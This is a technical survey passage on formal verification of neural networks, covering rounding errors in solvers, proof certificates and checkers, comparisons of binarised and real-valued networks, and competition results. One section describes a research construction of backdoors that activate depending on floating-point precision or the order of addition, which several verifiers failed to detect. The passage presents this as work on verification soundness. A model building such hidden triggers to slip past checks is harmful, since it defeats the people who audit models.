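| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ | 0 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

Over the real numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. Evaluated from left to right, it also gives 1 in double precision, but it gives 0 in single precision, which has only 24 significant binary digits and so rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴.

A neuron with 784 inputs adds 784 products in an order set by the software library. That order can depend on the hardware and on how many network inputs the program processes together. With parallel processors, it can change from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore produce several slightly different functions.

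### Rounding inside the solver

Reluplex uses floating point because a large network can require millions of pivots, and the multiplications and divisions in each pivot can make exact fractions very long. To limit rounding error, Katz and colleagues made the solver avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers where possible, and measure the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots. The solver measures this error by putting the current values of the free variables into the original equations, recalculating the other variables and adding up the differences.

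If the total error exceeds one millionth, the solver discards its current equations, returns to the original ones, and performs a short series of pivots that leads to the same set of free variables. This series accumulates less error than the longer one it replaces. Most of the experiments needed at most two such restorations.

Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. For example, suppose a variable's true lower bound is 0.4999999 and its true upper bound is 0.5. If an error raises the computed lower bound by 0.0000002, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, and the solver may close a branch that contains a counterexample.

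Integer-programming solvers round too. According to Szász and colleagues, Zombori and colleagues exploited this in 2021 by building a network that triggers numerical errors in the solver inside a complete verifier. When Szász and colleagues ran that network through several tools, MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly declared at least one image robust when none was. The double-precision version of β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ did not. Szász and colleagues attribute the errors to the failing tools' use of optimisation. Bound propagation can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which keeps the true value between them.

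### A tree of Farkas certificates

A Farkas certificate lets a separate program check the solver's result for one combination of phases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended this to whole queries and built it into Marabou. The certificate for a query is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each case split creates two branches, and each leaf contains a Farkas certificate or names a variable whose bounds contradict each other.

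Their example has inputs x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and computes

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)
- y = f₂

The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The tree has three leaves:

| Phases | Contradiction |
|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | b₁ ≤ 0, but b₁ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| First active, second inactive | f₂ = 0, but f₂ = y ≥ 0.25 |
| Both active | b₂ ≥ 0, but b₂ = −2(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −2 |

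When both ReLUs are active, the certificate gives these multipliers:

| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | −2 |
| −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 | 1 |
| b₁ − f₁ = 0 | −2 |

The multiplied equations add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. Since x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b₂ is at least 0, the left side is at most −2, so it cannot equal 0.

Rounding errors in the multipliers cannot make the checker accept a false proof, provided the checker does exact arithmetic. Every equation has 0 on the right, so any combination of them holds for every solution. If the solver had output −1.9999 instead of the first −2, the left side would still be at most −1.9999 and so could not equal 0. A larger error might remove the contradiction, but then the checker would reject the leaf.

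Some deductions need more than a linear combination. For instance, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5 by the definition of ReLU. The tree records such a step as a lemma, along with the rule that justifies it. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Checking the proof requires no search. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that each split covers both phases of one ReLU, and that each lemma follows a permitted rule. It then checks the contradiction at each leaf.

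Producing the tree could take a lot of computing resources, because Marabou may tighten thousands of bounds, many of which aren't needed for the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. The solver updates a list whenever it tightens the corresponding bound.

### What happened when a checker read the proofs

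Isac and colleagues tested Marabou's certificates on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" on 113 of the 180 queries. Producing certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query.

The trees for these 113 queries had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves. It accepted every leaf for 97 queries, and most of the others had only a few failures. Isac and colleagues then gave the rejected leaves to the SMT solver CVC5, whose arithmetic is more reliable. CVC5 confirmed that none had a solution, taking at most 20 seconds for each. Marabou had therefore answered these queries correctly, although some of its proofs were wrong.

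This also suggests using a faster solver for most of the work and an SMT solver with exact arithmetic to repair the few leaves where numerical errors make the faster solver fail. Exact SMT solvers do badly on whole networks, but they can repair these leaves quickly.

The 5.7% figure probably understates the full overhead of a certificate. For the experiment, Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that did not yet support proof production. Marabou also simplifies each query before proof production begins, and the certificate does not cover that step. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still lists proof production as compatible with only some of the solver's features.

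Proof size is another limit. The proof tree grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Later work, such as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), is aimed at making proofs smaller. But if a method always produced certificates of polynomial size, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

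### How far can anyone trust the checker?

The original checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so it too could make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover in which users can both run a program and prove facts about it.

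Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, developed this into a checker called Imarabou. They proved in Imandra that a valid combination of constraints at a leaf rules out every solution there. Trusting a whole tree also requires knowing that the program correctly checks the case splits and the ReLU lemmas. They proved several of the facts needed for this, but left complete certification to future work. They also report a trade-off between reliability and scalability compared with the C++ version.

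Yang and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that no fully verified proof checker existed for conventional network verifiers. Their own checker handles only binarised networks. Imarabou is not fully verified, because its machine-checked proof covers only its core.

Even a perfect checker, however, would only confirm a statement about real numbers.

### Counterexamples to a "proved" property

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images on which the running program contradicts the verifier. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the mixed-integer form to Gurobi, and proceeded as follows:

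1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by less than another ten-millionth made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted image on which the network came closest to changing its label.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of this image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. After each change they ran the real program, and they kept the changes that brought it closer to a wrong label.

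Suitable images for this attack exist for any continuous network that is robust on some inputs but not others. As one input gradually changes into another, the smallest margin in the surrounding box also changes gradually. Between a robust input and one with a counterexample, this minimum must take arbitrarily small positive values.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs with five implementations of the same convolution, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics card. They found contradictions in 82 of the 320 cases. The least accurate implementation, a fast method called Winograd convolution, produced contradictions in 32 of its 64 cases, while the others produced them in 8 to 18 cases each.

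Most ordinary images are not this close to the limit, so these figures don't show how often a typical proof fails. CROWN, a looser verifier that uses bound propagation, had some protection here because it needed a larger margin than the darkened digits had. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with one neuron exactly at its activation threshold. Over the real numbers, the neuron's output is always 0 and the competing class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷, so CROWN proved that the competing class always wins. In the program that runs, rounding errors could push the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ and change the label in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and clipping them to between −2 and 2 makes them look normal.

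### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues made a network's behaviour depend on where it runs. They added a backdoor to a network that classifies handwritten digits. One neuron in the backdoor computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and this result determines whether the backdoor corrupts the prediction. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

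Other versions respond to the order of addition. The table shows the accuracy of one such network with two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux:

| Library and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics card | 0.11% | 98.11% |

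With the same graphics card and library, the network is nearly always right or nearly always wrong depending on how many images the program processes at once.

Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images. All ten detected the backdoor in the table, but none detected the one that depends on precision or a harder version that depends on the order of operations. In the harder version, a neuron adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴ (or 2⁵³ in double precision), and then subtracts the same large number.

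In that order, every step is exact and the sum is 512. A verifier that adds the numbers in the same order computes an interval containing only 512, however carefully it rounds. But if the large number comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding as the program adds it, and the result is 0. None of the eight environments in the experiment used such an order, so this backdoor stayed inactive. A proof meant to hold on any computer must still allow for that order.

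Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound when the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They also prove that this guarantee fails in general when the order can vary. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard.

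These networks were built deliberately, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a weight of 2²⁴ next to a weight of 1. The attacks matter most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source.

### Including the program's arithmetic in the proof

One precaution is to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard argue that this does not guarantee robustness, because a network can magnify rounding errors by any factor. It may still be sensible for an honestly trained network.

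SMT solvers have a theory of floating-point arithmetic, so they can reason about it exactly. According to Jia and Rinard, the SMT-based network verifiers of the time did not use it because it was too slow. A bit-blasted formula for floating-point sums is very large. It also fixes one order of addition, so the proof would not cover a program that adds in a different order.

A proof that relies on exact rational arithmetic would apply only to a program that also computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that did.

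Some incomplete verifiers already add a margin for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard consider this more practical than exact arithmetic, but faster algorithms such as Winograd convolution require a different analysis from ordinary sums. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their proofs cover. In 2025, Szász and colleagues still knew of no verification method that was sound when the order of operations could vary.

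Numerical analysis bounds the rounding error of a plain sum of n terms, added in any order, by about n × u × S, where S is the sum of the terms' absolute values and u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 784 terms with S = 100, the bound is about 0.005. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount, but the extra width would accumulate from layer to layer and make properties harder to prove.

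Changing the network may be easier. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, the exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀ × s₁. If the program's error is always less than half of this spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. With a spacing of 0.01, for example, a computed value of 0.3704 becomes 0.37. Quantised networks that use integers throughout avoid the problem, provided the formula rounds the same way as the program.

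### Do binarised networks avoid the problem?

Jia and Rinard argue that binarised networks allow exact verification because they involve no floating-point arithmetic, and Yang and colleagues make the same point. This is true of the sums inside the network. Adding ones and minus ones gives whole numbers, which single precision represents exactly up to about 16.8 million. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the order therefore makes no difference. (Bfloat16, a 16-bit format on some AI chips, is exact only up to 256, so a program that kept the running sum in this format could get it wrong.)

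Batch normalisation can reintroduce the problem. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, all with weight 1, and b = 0, α = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 3. Let γ be the double-precision number nearest to 1/3, which is slightly less than 1/3. The threshold τ = −3γ is just above −1, so it rounds up to C = 0 and the formula requires at least two of the three inputs to be 1.

A program that calculates z = y/3 + γ in double precision does something else:

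| Inputs equal to 1 | Sum y | Exact z | Output in the formula | z in the program | Output of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.67 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.00000000000000002 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |

In the second row, the program rounds −1/3 to exactly −γ. Adding γ gives 0, which counts as positive. The program's neuron therefore needs only one input to be 1, while the formula's neuron needs two, so a property proved from this formula may not hold for the program.

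The encoder can also make a rounding error. If it calculates 3γ in double precision, it gets exactly 1, so C becomes −1 and the formula requires only one input. The two errors happen to match here, but they may not with other constants.

Such near-ties should be rare after ordinary training. If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers and the rounding error is at most 0.00001, about one neuron in 50,000 is at risk. But an attacker who chooses the constants can create as many near-ties as they want.

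Running the integer threshold instead of the normalisation prevents the mismatch, provided the developer calculates C with exact fractions. Yang and colleagues define their networks with whole-number biases, so the claim holds as stated for those networks.

Rounding can also cause errors in the first and last layers. In the first layer, a program that divides a pixel's brightness by a step size may round to the wrong level at a boundary, but with 8-bit pixels a table of 256 entries can replace the division. In the last layer, adding real-valued biases in floating point can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. The program can avoid this by comparing each pair of classes using the same whole-number threshold as the formula.

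## How do the two approaches compare in speed, size and accuracy?

Jia and Rinard made the direct comparison between the two kinds of network in 2020. They trained binarised versions of two convolutional networks and compared them with published results for real-valued networks with the same layers. They used MiniSatCS, their SAT solver with built-in counting. The real-valued results came from Xiao and colleagues, who used integer programming, so the experiment does not strictly compare SAT with SMT.

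The times are means per image and include building the formula. The photographs come from CIFAR-10.

| Images, ε | Network | Time, binarised | Time, real | Accuracy, binarised | Accuracy, real | Verifiable accuracy, binarised | Verifiable accuracy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Small | 0.016 s | 5.5 s | 97.4% | 98.7% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Digits, 0.1 | Large | 0.11 s | 157 s | 97.5% | 99.0% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
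| Digits, 0.3 | Small | 0.015 s | 7.1 s | 94.3% | 97.3% | 66.4% | 80.7% |
| Digits, 0.3 | Large | 0.12 s | 204 s | 96.4% | 97.5% | 77.6% | 59.6% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Small | 0.027 s | 66 s | 46.6% | 61.1% | 26.1% | 45.9% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Large | 0.175 s | 366 s | 47.4% | 61.4% | 30.5% | 41.4% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Small | 0.033 s | 61 s | 37.8% | 40.5% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Large | 0.18 s | 422 s | 35.0% | 42.8% | 22.6% | 19.8% |

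Verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster for the binarised networks, but their verifiable accuracy was lower. The difference was four or five percentage points on digits at ε = 0.1. On photographs at ε = 2/255, it was almost 20 points for the small network, partly because the binarised version misclassified many more of the unaltered images.

In two rows, both for the large network, the solver proved more images robust for the binarised version, but that version may not have been more robust. The 120-second time limit lowered the real-valued network's results in both rows, because an image on which the solver times out does not count as proved. On digits at ε = 0.3, 24.1% of the real-valued queries timed out. If all those images were robust, the real-valued network would reach 83.7%, well above the binarised network's 77.6%. On photographs at ε = 8/255, 5.4% of the real-valued queries timed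 out, so the true figure could be as high as 25.2%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested their large networks on only the first 1,000 images, because verification was slow. With that sample size, a result of 19.8% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is nearly as large as the binarised network's lead.

### What lies behind the speed-up

Building the formula took between 61% and 99.8% of the total time for the real-valued networks, because the encoder has to compute new bounds on the hidden neurons for each image. A SAT encoder only has to read through the weights, and it can reuse most of the result for other images. Even with building time excluded on both sides, the real-valued networks took 109 to about 15,900 times as long to solve. Computing the bounds is also part of the verification work, since without them the solver would have more cases to split.

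Jia and Rinard did not rerun the real-valued experiments, so the times probably come from different computers. Faster hardware could explain some of the difference in times, but not a factor of 338.

Training matters more, and binary weights and activations are not enough to make a network quick to verify. Both groups trained their networks to suit their solvers. Xiao and colleagues encouraged each ReLU to keep the same phase for all permitted inputs, while Jia and Rinard used sparse weights and low thresholds. Without the penalty on large thresholds, MiniSatCS took a mean of 2,443 seconds on the large digit network at ε = 0.3. This was twelve times the real-valued total of 204 seconds, although MiniSatCS had a time limit of an hour and the real-valued solver had two minutes.

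A fast solver does make more complicated queries practical. Jia and Rinard combined their small and large digit networks and rejected every image on which the two disagreed. An attack succeeds only if both networks put the altered image in the same wrong class. At ε = 0.3, such attacks existed for 17.2% of the test images, compared with 22.4% for the large network alone, and the solver took 0.003 seconds per image. The pair classified 93.3% of unaltered images correctly, three percentage points fewer than the large network. An attacker could still cause an image to be rejected, which this test does not count as a success.

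### Real-valued networks since 2020

Real-valued networks now have much higher verifiable accuracy than those in the 2020 comparison. Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen produced with certified training, which penalises a bound on the network's worst error within the permitted box. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

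| Photographs | Binarised, 2020: accuracy | Binarised, 2020: verifiable | Real, 2026: accuracy | Real, 2026: verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| ε = 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The binarised network led at ε = 8/255 but now trails by 13 points. This table doesn't isolate the effect of binarisation, because the newer networks have a different architecture and benefit from six more years of research on training. Measuring how much of the gap would remain requires training binarised networks with current methods.

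Verification time is still a problem for the real-valued networks. A wider version of the network for ε = 2/255 was more accurate, at 85.4%, but its verifiable accuracy was only 60.3% because α,β-CROWN timed out on 1,433 images. Those timeouts alone would take more than 16 days if the queries ran one after another. Verifying Jia and Rinard's large binarised network on all 10,000 images would take about half an hour, at 0.175 seconds per image.

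The tools have also become much faster. In 2026, three of them answered all 186 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds to prove each of the first 45, which, judging by their order, are property 1 on the 45 networks. In 2017, Reluplex needed 110 hours for 41 of these. The speedup is several thousandfold, partly because of better hardware, and is at least as large as the advantage that binarised networks had in 2020. It may not carry over to image classifiers, though. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input region into small pieces, which is impractical with thousands of pixels.

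### Which tools lead the competition

VNN-COMP provides the broadest comparison of current tools. To keep it fair, all tools run on hardware of equal cost, and developers choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third among seven ranked tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next table shows the 2026 results for the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 queries. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points, so the maximum score is 2,400.

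| Place | Tool | Score | Answers "property holds" | Counterexamples | Recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
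| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, both combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Vibecheck was written in two months with an AI coding assistant and finished close behind α,β-CROWN.

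NeuralSAT is the highest-placed tool that uses DPLL(T), the SMT architecture. Marabou did not take part in either year. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries correctly, but 86 penalties of 150 points each reduced its score there to zero. If it had left those 86 queries unanswered, it would have finished third, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

The organisers' error count includes missing counterexamples as well as incorrect results, so not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled the counterexamples it wrote out, and the table shows no credit for any of them. The rules for counterexamples also became stricter in 2026, and the input must now satisfy the specification exactly. In earlier years, an input slightly outside the permitted region still counted, so one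 tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for "refuting" it. A tool still earns its points if the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers don't then penalise tools that claimed a proof.

The scoring can also give credit for answers that are not proofs. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If it finds no violation, it may answer that the property holds, which its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". It received credit for 204 such answers, including 115 on ACAS Xu.

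SuperSimple, which Kaulen wrote as a baseline, searches for counterexamples with an adversarial attack and then tries bound propagation once, without splitting cases. It solved 1,551 queries, or 46% of the total. Many were easy to refute, since 1,007 of those results were counterexamples and 544 were proofs. α,β-CROWN found 1,982 proofs, and much of the difference comes from case splitting and tighter bounds.

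### Binarised traffic-sign networks

One benchmark in the competition consists of binarised networks. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three of them to recognise 43 classes of German road sign:

| Image size | Parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

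The few real-valued parameters belong to batch normalisation. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan chose three images at random and asked whether they were robust to changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, for 45 queries in total. Each query had a 480-second limit.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 queries, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. No tool proved any property, and nine queries remained open. NeuralSAT entered every benchmark in the regular track but does not appear in the results for this benchmark, which means it timed out on every query.

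The tools are poorly suited to sign functions, which have loose linear bounds and no useful gradient for attacks. None of the thirteen tool descriptions mentions the counting constraints that SAT-based verifiers use for binarised neurons, so the competition doesn't show how well a solver such as MiniSatCS would perform here.

A SAT solver might not find many proofs either, because at least 80% of the properties are false and at most nine could be proved. The networks also differ from those that Jia and Rinard verified in milliseconds, because Eraşcu and Postovan designed them for accuracy and do not mention sparse weights, low thresholds or training against attacks.

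### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to encode than ordinary ReLU networks, mainly because of attention. The competition includes two small vision transformers, with two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The α,β-CROWN team proposed them and replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier.

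The property is robustness at ε = 1/255, with 100 images per network and 100 seconds per image. The team removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample and those whose robustness simple bound propagation could prove. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 properties, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70 and NeuralSAT 63. Each proof covers every image in the permitted box, but the bounds on attention are approximate, so the tools are not guaranteed to answer every query.

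ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, and it received full marks. That result needs independent confirmation. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark may not expose unsound tools, its designers warn, because they had filtered out most of the false properties. ACT also had ten recorded errors on other benchmarks.

In a second benchmark, one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. Some of the generating networks are vision transformers. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The two best tools answered 20 of the 21 queries.

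In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, tools verify a small text classifier for a chatbot that must recognise, for example, when a user asks whether it is a robot. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier, a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons, reads a version reduced to 30 numbers. The permitted inputs are those in the smallest box around the points produced by altering a sentence in ways that preserve its meaning. Two tools answered all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

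A proof here covers every point in the box, but it does not verify Sentence-BERT. Another paraphrase could land outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence. Ladner and colleagues also cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Hai Duong and colleagues that works towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain bounds what a network can compute, so such a method can prove properties but is not complete by itself.

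### How large a network can a solver handle?

According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), the networks and properties became larger and more complex every year from 2020 to 2022. The next table lists the largest networks on which each approach has produced results in the work described so far. A different network of the same size may be much easier or harder to verify, so these sizes are not hard limits.

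| Method | Year | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT with clauses (Narodytska and colleagues) | 2018 | 500 binarised neurons | 1,528 of 1,800 queries solved |
| SAT with built-in counting (Jia and Rinard) | 2020 | About 62,000 binarised neurons and 2.5 million weights, roughly 90% of them zero | No timeouts |
| SAT with verified proof checking (Yang and colleagues) | 2025 | Up to 400 binarised neurons | 124 of 125 proofs checked |
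| Bit-vectors (Giacobbe and colleagues) | 2020 | 2,238 neurons with 6-bit numbers | Solved; failed with 7 bits |
| Simplex (Reluplex) | 2017 | 300 ReLUs | 166 of 171 queries solved |
| Simplex with clause learning (PICID) | 2025 | 512–1,024 ReLUs | 269 of 540 queries solved |
| Bound propagation with clause learning (NeuralSAT) | 2026 | 138 million parameters | 15 of 18 queries solved |
| Bound propagation with branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | 2026 | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 queries solved |

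The figures for Jia and Rinard's large network for photographs follow from its layer sizes. The network with 138 million parameters is VGG16, an image classifier.

NeuralSAT can verify networks several orders of magnitude larger than PICID can, although both use clause learning. The difference comes from the theory solver, which is simplex in PICID and bound propagation on a graphics card in NeuralSAT. An SMT architecture can therefore handle large networks if its theory solver is fast enough.

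But the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties but answered only 8 of 80 queries about a 275-parameter network whose task is to keep a simulated quadrotor stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80. Some of the VGG16 queries change only a single pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a fixed phase, whereas the stability queries cover a region of the quadrotor's possible states.

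In another benchmark, SAT ReLU, the difficulty is purely logical. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and translated each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Four tools solved all 100 instances. PyRAT solved 89 and nnenum 31, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers. An ordinary SAT solver would normally solve each of the original formulas in a fraction of a second.
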